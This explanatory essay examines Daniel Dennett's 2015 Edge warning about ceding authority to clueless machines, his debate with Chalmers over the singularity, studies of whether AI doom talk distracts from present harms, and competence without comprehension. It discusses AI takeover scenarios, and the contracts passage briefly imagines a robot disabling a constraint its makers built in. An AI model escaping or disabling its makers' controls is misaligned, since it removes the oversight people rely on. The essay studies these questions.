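# Dennett's warning about ceding judgment to mindless machines: the 2015 Edge essay and its sequels

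## What the 2015 essay said

In January 2015 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett published *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, an essay of about a thousand words, on the website Edge.org. He argued that people were already handing decisions to machines that perform well but understand nothing, and would keep doing so because each handover looked sensible at the time. Dennett thought this was the real danger, rather than the one several well-known scientists and technologists were then warning about, that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day outgrow human control. He returned to the subject in later years, most prominently in 2023, when he warned against "counterfeit people", his term for AI systems that can pass as human.

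Dennett (1942–2024) worked mainly in the philosophy of mind and wrote widely on evolution and religion. He taught at Tufts University in Massachusetts from 1971 until he retired at the end of 2022, and published 21 books, according to Tufts's *Remembering Daniel C. Dennett, University and Fletcher Professor of Philosophy Emeritus*. He also chaired the committee that ran the first three Loebner Prize competitions, which were restricted versions of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program.

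The essay was Dennett's answer to the Edge annual question. John Brockman, a literary agent who ran Edge as an online salon, had asked its members one question every January since 1998, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Edge Question 02015* (2015). The 2015 question was "What do you think about machines that think?", and Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) lists 186 responses. Brockman's preamble leaned towards catastrophe, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom on superintelligence and the astronomer Martin Rees on "Our Final Hour", and quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking's recent remark that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The AI researcher Steve Omohundro recalled in *Edge Essay* (2015) that contributors did not see one another's answers before submitting their own.

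### Singularity and superintelligence

The idea that Dennett set out to deflate goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than any person could, and that machine could design one better still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in 1983 and popularized it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He defined it there as a point at which existing models of the world stop working, and predicted that the human era would end shortly after people created a superhuman intelligence. He said he would be surprised if that happened before 2005 or after 2030.

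People have used the word "singularity" loosely ever since. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, separated three senses. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers took the core sense to lie between these two: Good's intelligence explosion, with or without the infinities. That process ends in superintelligence, a system far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Chalmers held that this gap is at least as large as the one between a mouse and the most intelligent human.

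Dennett uses a cruder notion of the singularity. In his first sentence, he describes it as the moment when AI surpasses its creators in intelligence "and takes over the world". Chalmers's core sense doesn't include a takeover; he listed an end to poverty and a cure for all known diseases among the possible results, alongside the end of the human race. Dennett's sentence leaves out Good's mechanism of repeated self-improvement. Combining self-improvement with the takeover gives the popular meaning of the word, the supposed moment when AI surpasses its makers in intelligence, improves itself and takes over.

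### The essay in its own order

Dennett begins by comparing the singularity to an urban legend, as his title does. He writes that it combines some scientific plausibility with a punch line that makes people shudder, that robots would rule us, but he never calls it impossible. He likens it to the playground story that a person who sneezes, belches and farts at the same moment will die. He then names three "illustrious converts", Elon Musk, Hawking and Chalmers, and presents the worriers' argument that it would be prudent to start preparing now even if the event is a thousand years away.

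Asked about machines that think, Dennett replies that the alarm distracts from "a more pressing problem". After centuries of work, he argues, people understand nature well enough to control many aspects of their own destinies, and they are about to give that control away to "artificial agents that can't think". He says this disaster could happen with the machines of 2015, without further theoretical breakthroughs or continued progress under Moore's law, the trend by which the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

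People cede judgment to machines in steps, and Dennett calls the process insidious because each step "makes good local sense". He starts at the bottom of what he calls a staircase. He says only a fool would now do large sums by hand when a calculator is faster and almost perfectly reliable, and that there is no point in memorising train timetables that a phone can display. A GPS receiver is not conscious and cannot think in any meaningful sense, but it keeps track of a traveller's position better than the traveller does.

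Dennett places doctors much higher up the scale and asserts that they increasingly depend on diagnostic systems "provably more reliable than any human diagnostician". He asks whether a patient would want the doctor to overrule such a system when a life is at stake. His example is Watson, IBM's question-answering system, though his claim about it is conditional. If Watson turns out to diagnose better than human experts, doctors will be morally obliged to use it, and a doctor who defies it will be inviting a malpractice suit. He considers whether Watson thinks "beside the point". He sees no field as clearly exempt, and says law and even science done by hand could become niche pursuits, like making artisanal pottery and hand-knitted sweaters.

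Dennett then recalls that early AI researchers tried to keep two enterprises apart. Artificial intelligence was to be engineering, which had to get the job done "by hook or by crook" and copied human thought only where that worked. Cognitive simulation was to be psychology and neuroscience done with computer models, so a model that made recognisably human mistakes counted as a success. The public, Dennett says, has lost sight of this distinction and takes AI to mean something humanoid that passes the Turing test. The recent successes came from the engineering side, where researchers had largely turned away from human thought processes and used great computing power to extract patterns from data, without trying to make the machines understand anything.

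Dennett also concedes that the results had impressed many cognitive scientists so much that they were reconsidering, and that there turned out to be much to learn about the brain from data-mining and machine learning. This fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the essay because, if he is right, the engineered systems may have more in common with minds than his contrast suggests. He does not follow this up.

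Dennett believes that people who see a machine do something remarkable wrongly imagine an agent much like themselves. He calls what is actually there a "bizarrely truncated, two-dimensional fabric", which is powerful because it lacks the overhead of a human mind: the distractions, worries, memories, emotional commitments and allegiances. It is "a mindless slave, the latest advance in auto-pilots". He offers this description and metaphor without an argument, though much of the essay depends on it.

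Even so, Dennett sees nothing wrong with turning over "the drudgery of thought" to such machines, provided two conditions are met.

The first condition is that people do not delude themselves about the machine. Dennett thinks this is very hard to meet because people always tend to credit such systems with too much understanding. He cites Eliza, an early conversation program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, as the notorious example. This delusion leads people to ask a system to do more than its designers built it to do, and to trust its results when they should not.

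The second is that people keep their own cognitive skills from wasting away. "Use it or lose it", he writes. If the machines ever shut down, people who depend on them may be helpless. His example is an Internet crash, which he expects would cause a general panic in which people could wreck society within days. He was already concerned about this dependence in 2012, when the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed a set of commentaries on Chalmers's paper, including Dennett's. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers reported that Dennett thought dependence on the Internet a more important topic than the singularity.

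The essay ends by saying that "the real danger" is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence", rather than machines more intelligent than people taking control of human destinies.

At least one other answer to Brockman's question gave nearly the same warning. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), a selection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with smarter-than-human AI, includes an excerpt from the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan. They warned against putting machines in charge of decisions that the machines lack the intelligence to make. Contributors wrote without seeing each other's work, so neither essay was a response to the other. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allowed that people may eventually have to worry about all-powerful machine intelligence and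 claimed only that their own worry comes first, whereas Dennett called only his own worry "real".

### The argument in premises

Dennett wrote for a general readership and did not set his argument out formally. It can take the following form.

1. The distraction premise. The singularity is a remote prospect that spreads in the manner of an urban legend, and alarm about it draws attention away from a nearer danger.
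2. The cluelessness premise. The machines that now do intellectual work have competence, meaning that they succeed reliably at a task, but they lack comprehension: they do not grasp what they are doing and why, well enough to notice when the usual method no longer applies.
3. The reasonable-steps premise. People cede authority to a machine when they let its output settle a decision that a person used to make. Each time they do so they have a good reason, because the machine does that task better, and no field is clearly exempt.
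4. The overreliance premise. People credit these machines with more understanding than they have, and so trust their output in cases where the machines' record does not justify the trust.
5. The deskilling premise. People who leave a task to a machine lose the ability to do it themselves, and are helpless if the machine stops.

Dennett concludes that unless people guard against overreliance and deskilling, they will give clueless machines authority far beyond the machines' competence. He considers this the real danger, rather than a takeover by machines more intelligent than people.

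The third premise, taken alone, describes something benign. The machine does its job well in every example on the staircase, and a society that delegated only arithmetic to calculators and only navigation to GPS would have ceded nothing beyond the machines' competence. The overreach enters with the fourth premise, because people who misjudge what a machine understands will delegate tasks beyond its competence. The second premise explains why that misjudgment is harmful, although Dennett leaves the connection largely implicit and the definition of comprehension above spells it out. A person who understands a task may notice that a case is unusual and hesitate, while a machine without understanding may produce its answer anyway. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in the excerpt that MIRI reprinted, ask how anyone is to know when the machine has left its comfort zone.

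The fifth premise, as Dennett states it, leads to a separate harm. A crash of the Internet would hurt people who had relied on it only for tasks it did competently, so his closing sentence about misplaced authority does not cover the case. The two harms would combine if people who had lost a skill could no longer check the machine that had taken it over, a natural extension of the argument that Dennett does not make in 2015.

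The other premises do not depend on the first. Machines could be clueless, and people could trust them too much, whether a superintelligence were ten years away or impossible. The conclusion does depend on the first premise, because it claims that this misplaced trust is the real danger and superintelligence a distraction from it.

Dennett supports these claims with examples and appeals to common experience. He cites no study of diagnostic accuracy, no measurement of how often people trust a system wrongly, and no case in which someone ceded too much authority and came to harm. He also does not explain how to tell where a machine's competence ends, which readers would need to know to act on his warning. He proposes no law, technical standard or form of training. His one call to action is that people should work now to avert the Internet crash because it "could happen any day", but he does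 not say how.

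## Is the singularity an urban legend, and does fearing it distract?

Dennett's distraction premise combines three claims that he makes within a few sentences. The legend claim is that the idea of the singularity spreads because it is frightening and possible in principle. The remoteness claim is that the singularity is too distant or unlikely to be worth planning for. The distraction claim is that people who focus on it attend less to a nearer danger. Each claim could be true even if the other two were false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

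### Why a frightening idea spreads

Dennett takes plausibility and a shudder as marks of an urban legend. Both probably do help a story spread, but they help true stories too. People repeat warnings about nuclear war and pandemics partly because they are plausible and frightening, and that is no reason to think either danger is imaginary. In Dennett's playground example, readers laugh at the child who believes the story about the fatal sneeze because they already know it is false, which they did not learn by studying how children pass it on. With the singularity, people still disagree about whether the story is false.

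The legend claim does support the more modest conclusion that if people believe a story because it thrills them, neither the number of believers nor the fame of the converts Dennett names is good evidence that it is true. A reader who worries only because Stephen Hawking worried has reason to worry less. But this does not rebut actual arguments, and Chalmers, one of the three converts, had published one in 2010. In that paper, he wrote that academics had mostly ignored the singularity, perhaps because it seemed so speculative.

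Dennett's argument is stronger when he mocks people who go straight from "in principle I guess it's possible" to alarm. Many things are possible in principle that nobody should prepare for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, agreed in a 2016 reader comment on the economics site Econlib that mere possibility means nothing and "only probabilities matter". The dispute is therefore about how likely the singularity is, and Dennett says little about that in his 2015 essay beyond a reference to "decades of AI hype".

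### Chalmers's argument and Dennett's objections

Chalmers set out his case in numbered premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence.

1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI before long.
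2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries if no defeater prevents it.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, active prevention and disinclination.

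Chalmers supports premise 1 mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine. A simulation close enough to reproduce its behaviour would count as AI, even if people still had little theory of how intelligence works. For premise 2, he argues that people keep improving a technology once they have it. For premise 3, he uses Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

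The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised a mathematical objection to Premise 3 in the 2012 symposium. If each generation's gain in intelligence is smaller than the last by a constant factor, the gains add up to a finite limit. Gains of 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on never total more than 16. Chalmers replied that he had defined each generation as exceeding the one before by at least some fixed amount, δ. After n steps the total gain is at least nδ, which eventually passes any limit. He acknowledged that a sceptic could still doubt whether every generation would gain that much, so the definition does not settle the question.

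Some contributors to the 2015 Edge question attacked the mechanism more directly than Dennett did. In MIRI's selection of the responses, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich listed four steps that a self-improving system must repeat: running experiments on the world, discovering simplifying structures, building new computing mechanisms, and giving those mechanisms the autonomy and resources to continue the cycle. He knew of no system that had done this, and he thought engineers could easily withhold the resources. Peter Norvig, another computer scientist, doubted that intelligence was as powerful as Good assumed. He had spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would not have found one either.

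According to Chalmers, Dennett's commentary in the symposium did not challenge the premises. Chalmers reports one concrete objection, that any human-devised measure of intelligence would be so human-centred that it would distort what it measured. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so a machine that far surpassed them on it would matter enormously.

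Dennett gave fuller reasons later. In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he accepted that a singularity was possible in principle but called the task "orders of magnitude larger and more difficult than the cheerleaders have claimed" (quoted in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, Maden, 2024). In March 2019 he debated Chalmers before more than 1,200 people in Brooklyn. In the transcript, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), Dennett makes two arguments, one about what is worth building and one about difficulty.

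Dennett doubted that the grander AI projects were worth doing, and compared them to a bridge across the Atlantic. Such a bridge is possible, but he said nobody would build it in a thousand years because it would cost too much and be foolish. He applied this to conscious AI in particular. He had no doubt that it was possible, since people are conscious and are, in his phrase, "robots made of robots made of robots". But the world already has plenty of conscious agents, and he expected manufactured ones to be worse.

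In Chalmers's scheme, the Atlantic bridge is a case of disinclination, which makes it a defeater. His conclusion allows for it, because he claimed only that superintelligence will come if no defeater intervenes. This may be why he and Dennett found so little to dispute. Dennett said he disagreed with almost nothing in Chalmers's opening remarks, and Chalmers did not expect superintelligence within fifty years. They differed over whether people would choose to stop at useful tools, which Chalmers thought unlikely given the incentives to go further.

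The bridge is a weak analogy on this point. A bridge is useless until it reaches the far shore, so somebody has to decide in advance that the whole bridge is worth its cost. A somewhat better AI system is useful as soon as it works and can fund the next one, so AI doesn't require such a decision. Dennett's own reasonable-steps premise describes this pattern. If people hand over their decisions through steps that each make sense locally, they could build a superintelligence the same way, without anyone having judged the whole project worthwhile. Dennett would need to explain why the pattern holds for delegating to machines but not for building them.

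Dennett's point about consciousness also covers less than it seems to. In a question sent to the debate, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether there was a middle ground between conscious entities and tools, namely programs that are not conscious but pursue goals in the real world with any degree of competence. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems could lack consciousness in any interesting sense. A world with enough conscious agents might still want such systems, and Chalmers observed that what they can do is what matters for human survival.

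Dennett estimated that Watson, which had taken an unknown number of "person-centuries" of brilliant work, amounted to a fraction of one percent of an intelligent, conscious AI. He said that turning it into an autonomous agent would take many more person-centuries, and that nobody knew how to do it. Chalmers pointed out that Watson was essentially knowledge engineering, a large database with a good way of retrieving and applying its contents, while the excitement in the field was about machine learning, in which a system improves by training. This weakens Dennett's estimate considerably, because he was estimating the work left in an approach that most researchers had abandoned. His estimate also included the work of achieving consciousness, which a superintelligence may not need.

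### Distance and uncertainty

Dennett's 2015 essay treats the timing of the singularity as a reason for impatience with those who worry about it. He answers their call for early planning with "on the contrary" but does not say how distant an event must be before planning for it becomes pointless.

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a post by Rob Bensinger from the same month, argues that a danger can deserve work now even if it is far away. Bensinger was answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher John Searle. He does not mention Dennett, but two of his points apply to the essay. The first is that it may take longer to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, safe than to build it. If AGI were 200 years away and a safe version were 250 years away, the long wait would be no comfort.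 Bensinger noted that safety usually lags behind capability in existing systems, and he concluded that safety research would need a large head start.

The second point is that uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive is no reason to think it is far off. Brooks had cited a study showing that predictions about AI were mostly guesses and mostly wrong, and then told readers to relax because human-level AI was very far off. Bensinger compared this with predicting powered flight in 1850. Given the long record of failure, a well-informed person could reasonably have doubted that aeroplanes would come within sixty years, but had no basis for saying that they were centuries away. Dennett was open to the same objection in 2019, when he said that people who thought autonomous superintelligence was coming soon "are just wrong", partly because nobody knew how to build it.

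Bensinger also pointed out that the people raising the alarm did not necessarily expect human-level AI soon. In a 2013 survey of the most cited authors in AI, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2024, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. Bostrom, whose book had set off the public debate, thought these estimates put too little probability on later dates.

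The case for an early start also has a weakness, because it assumes that safety work done now will fit machines nobody has designed. Bensinger's precedent is cryptography, where researchers prepared codes that could withstand quantum computers well before anyone had built a large one. But those researchers could work out mathematically what a quantum computer could break, and nobody has a comparable specification for a superintelligence.

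Forecasts made in 2026 still differ by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median expert date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. It used a demanding definition of AGI, a system better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting site Metaculus (July 2026), using different criteria, put the first general AI system at October 2032. Measured progress has been fast. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the length of task a leading model completes half the time had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. These figures don't forecast the singularity, which would also require Good's self-improvement to work, but human-level AI no longer belongs among events that might be a thousand years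 away.

### Whether alarm distracts

Many others have made the distraction claim since 2015, especially after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The 2024 paper *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A UK House of Lords committee did not rule out catastrophe but held that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyber attacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024).

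Fear of the singularity distracts from the nearer danger only if people's attention is limited and the attention they give the singularity would otherwise go to that danger. Neither condition is guaranteed. A frightening story about AI might lead people to look harder at AI in general, which would help Dennett's cause, or it might draw attention from some unrelated subject.

Chalmers answered a version of the distraction claim in 2012, after Dennett had called dependence on the Internet a more important topic than the singularity. He replied that this did not make the singularity unimportant. If there was even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, he argued, at least a hundred or so people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the Internet and millions to think about the environment. This is a good defence of a small research field, but it does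 less to justify alarm on the scale that Dennett had in mind in 2015, or that arose in 2023, when concern about existential risk from AI reached the White House and Downing Street.

The most direct test so far comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each study, one group read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants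 rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

The existential headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. If the headlines also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

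| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the seven results suggests that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In Study 2, people who had read those headlines expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. The only clear effect was in the opposite direction. In Study 1, the existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm as well. In every group of Study 3, participants rated immediate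 harms as more likely than existential ones.

This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about trade-offs, because a person can give every risk the highest rating, whereas legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks, which does force a choice, but their published test relies on the ratings. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

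The evidence about what politicians and companies do consists mostly of examples. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. According to the argument, if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today. This charge is more political than Dennett's, since he accused nobody of gaining from the alarm.

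Swoboda and colleagues judged the distraction argument largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives dominate policy discussions in many industries, and tobacco and energy executives did so while playing down risks. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. The team also argued that attention is not always zero-sum, because rules made for present harms may reduce existential risk too.

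One of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so readers may want to check the reasoning carefully. Its main gap is that it has no comparison case. Newsom's bills show that politicians kept dealing with present harms while others talked about extinction, but not how many such bills would have passed without that talk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about current harms might put resources into removing biased and toxic material from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider ineffective.

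None of this work measures the neglect Dennett complained of. Hoes and Gilardi count bias, misinformation and job losses among AI's immediate harms, and Swoboda and colleagues discuss a similar list, but the nearer danger Dennett saw was that people would trust machines beyond their competence. Alarm about superintelligence could reduce that danger or increase it. People who have read that AI may escape human control might hesitate before letting it decide anything important. Or they might conclude that a technology about to outthink humanity must already understand what it is doing, and trust it more. The alarm would then add to the overreliance Dennett feared rather than merely distract from it.

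## What it means for a machine to be competent but clueless

In the 2015 essay, Dennett calls machines clueless and mindless, says that they can't think, and remarks that a GPS receiver is not conscious. One of these claims may be true of a machine while the others are false. His warning depends on machines lacking comprehension, which is easy to confuse with lacking consciousness, agency or personhood.

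An observer can measure competence by counting successes. Comprehension is harder to see because it includes noticing when the usual method no longer applies. A shop till and an experienced cashier may be equally good at adding up prices, but if someone has entered a loaf of bread at £4,000, the cashier will stop, while the till will print the receipt. Because the difference shows only in unusual cases, repeated success in ordinary ones is weak evidence of comprehension.

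Consciousness ordinarily means having experiences, but in Brockman's transcript of the 2019 debate, Dennett says that what matters is whether a system can examine its own internal states, then examine that examination, and so on indefinitely. He believed that no non-human animal can. Agency is the pursuit of goals, and a chess program has a little of it because it selects moves that lead towards a win. Personhood here means being someone others can hold responsible for their promises and actions. A dog feels pain and pursues goals, but it isn't a person in this sense because nobody can hold it to a promise.

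### Why competence can come first

In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) traced the idea of competence without comprehension to Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. In 1868 a critic, MacKenzie, complained that, on Darwin's theory, making a perfect and beautiful machine did not require knowing how to make it. MacKenzie thought this absurd, but Dennett considered it an accurate summary of the theory. Natural selection produced the eagle's eye without understanding anything. The larva of the caddis fly has a food sieve that closely resembles a lobster trap, and both are designed as they are for similar reasons. People who make lobster traps can state most of those reasons, but neither the larva nor natural selection represents them anywhere. Similarly, a cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, without understanding why it does so.

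Turing found something similar in calculation. Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job, and many of the people who did it were women with degrees in mathematics. They understood arithmetic, but in 1936 Turing showed that the work didn't require this understanding. A device that responds only to the symbol in front of it and its own current state can do arithmetic perfectly, and can carry out any other procedure that someone can break down into such steps.

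Dennett held that competence can exist without comprehension. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), he also argued that competence usually comes first and that comprehension, where it appears at all, grows out of it. Children use words long before they understand what words are, and their understanding develops slowly through practice. He considered even adults' understanding "partial and variable".

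Dennett's ladder of minds, which he admitted was made of caricatures, shows what the growth might look like. Darwinian creatures act on inherited instinct, and Skinnerian creatures learn by trial and error. Popperian creatures test an action in an internal model before risking it in the world. Gregorian creatures, of which humans are the only full example, have many models and can ask which one suits the situation. This ability is close to comprehension as defined above, since a creature that can ask whether a model fits can also notice when it doesn't.

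Dennett's rat, which learns to avoid a dangerous food after one bad experience, falls between two rungs. It seems to have updated a model of the world, but it is relying on an association with a smell, and an experimenter can easily trick it. Dennett calls this association "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model". It works well in the conditions that shaped it, so nobody watching the rat in those conditions would detect the substitution.

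Dennett thought comprehension comes in degrees. In the 2009 paper, he used computers as examples of partial comprehension, and conceded that as a machine's competence grows, the claim that it comprehends nothing at all becomes "less and less persuasive". He pointed out that living cells consist of parts that are not alive, and asked why comprehension alone should be impossible to build from parts that lack it. This view fits poorly with the word "clueless" in an essay published six years later. Dennett did write "basically clueless", which allows for some comprehension, but on his own view the description could only be provisional.

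John Searle used a similar observation for the opposite purpose. He imagined himself in a room, following rules for matching Chinese symbols and producing sensible replies without knowing any Chinese. As *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* explains, he wanted to show that a system could pass the Turing test while understanding nothing, and that purely formal processes are never enough for understanding. Dennett agreed that competence can exist without comprehension, but he thought that more competence of the same kind would eventually produce understanding, and in 2019 he called the thought experiment defective.

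*Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (Clatterbuck 2018) quotes a rule for attributing comprehension from Dennett's 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*: if we can explain competence "without appeal to comprehension", we should leave comprehension out. The rule guards against sentimental readings of animal behaviour. Applied strictly, though, it would deny comprehension to every computer, because a patient enough engineer could in principle explain any output as a long series of arithmetical operations. It would also deny comprehension to people, since a neuroscientist could in principle explain their behaviour in a similarly mechanical way. The rule is therefore useful only if we use it to compare explanations that people can actually use.

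Clatterbuck also argues that the rule depends on strong assumptions about what kinds of minds exist and how they evolved. Those assumptions concern animals, but a program trained on human writing has a very different history. Dennett had a separate reason for doubting that computers would comprehend soon. According to *How humans became intelligent*, The Economist's review of the 2017 book, he thought they lacked the autonomy and social practices from which human comprehension grew.

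### The intentional stance

Dennett's best-known idea about minds, the intentional stance, makes "clueless" harder to define. Taking the intentional stance means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Dennett developed the idea in the early 1970s with the example of a person who plays against a chess computer and has three ways to predict its next move.

A player could predict the computer's moves by taking the physical stance, which means working out the state of every component and applying the laws of physics. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* compares this with Laplace's idea that one could predict the universe from the positions of its particles and the forces on them. This is possible in principle but hopeless during a game. A player who knew the program could instead take the design stance and work out what the machine will do if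 it functions as its designers intended, but for a strong program this is also too laborious. That leaves the intentional stance, in which the player assumes that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and chooses rationally, and then looks for its best move. If the program has a fault, the prediction will fail and someone will have to return to the design or the hardware.

Dennett uses the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict in this way. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) stresses that a thing need not be conscious or really have thoughts to qualify, so some computers undeniably do.

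*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes the unity condition, a stricter test for beliefs and desires than whether we can describe something as having them. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food brings them together and allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible. One can also say that a thermostat closed the switch because it wanted the room at 65 degrees and believed that the room was colder. But a thermostat has one mechanism and one response, so this adds nothing to a description of the mechanism.

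People also disagree about what the stance implies. *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter about whether a system "is" an agent*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that nothing, human beings included, is or isn't an agent independently of an observer. That reading would make Dennett's later attack on counterfeit people harder to defend. For the 2015 essay, it is enough that a clueless machine may, in Dennett's terms, still have beliefs. A driver who misses a turn, for example, can predict what the GPS will do by supposing that it believes the car is on the wrong road and wants to get it back to the route. Dennett half admits the point when he says that the Internet is not an intelligent agent and adds in brackets, "well, in some ways it is".

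It is useful to distinguish having beliefs from having beliefs about one's own beliefs. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 1996), an essay on the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, argues that to manage a wider range of tasks, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue would have to monitor its own thinking for inefficient habits, ruts, oversights and dead ends. Dennett calls something that can do this a higher-order intentional system, and he saw little sign of this ability in Deep Blue. Such monitoring would let a machine notice that its usual method had stopped working. Dennett also held that nothing can be morally responsible without it.

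### Tools, colleagues and contracts

Responsibility became central to Dennett's advice about what to build. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) wrote that "we're making tools, not colleagues", and that the great danger is failing to appreciate the difference. A colleague can be "moved by reasons", a phrase he took from Immanuel Kant, and so may change a plan because an argument against it is good. In the debate that year he added that an artificial colleague could share the authorship of a decision and the moral responsibility for it. He thought existing AI was nowhere near that.

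To show how much such machines lacked, Dennett described asking students in a Tufts seminar to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, rather than as a stand-in for its owner. The difficulty was making a robot that had, and deserved, the legal status of a morally responsible agent, not getting it to hold a pen or understand the clauses. Small children do not have that status either.

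Dennett thought a robot could not make a credible promise because it would have too little to lose by breaking it. Courts can take away a person's liberty, but confinement would barely inconvenience an AI. Its makers could give it a craving to roam, but a cunning machine that understood its own workings might find a way to switch the craving off. Taking the machine apart would not kill it if someone had kept a copy of its software. Dennett compared such a robot to Superman, who is too invulnerable to make a credible promise. He then asked readers to imagine that people could be backed up every week. Someone backed up on Friday night could dive off a high bridge without a bungee cord on Saturday and be restored on Sunday with no memory of the fall.

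The argument is ingenious but proves less than Dennett wants. Companies can't be imprisoned, but they can sign binding contracts because a court can seize their assets. A court could also take something from a robot that owned property or needed paid computing time to pursue its goals. Dennett could reply that a company's promise is credible only because the people behind it can suffer. That is a fair point, but it makes the capacity to suffer the issue, rather than backups.

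The contract test also measures something other than comprehension. Dennett allows that the robot might understand every clause and still be unable to bind itself, because it cannot be hurt. A machine could therefore fail the test, and count as a tool, without being clueless. Responding to reasons is a better sign of comprehension, and machines have changed in this respect since he wrote. A 2026 language model will often revise an answer when a user points out a mistake. To show that the model responded to the reason, one would also have to check that it keeps a correct answer when the user's objection is bad.

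### Russell's middle ground

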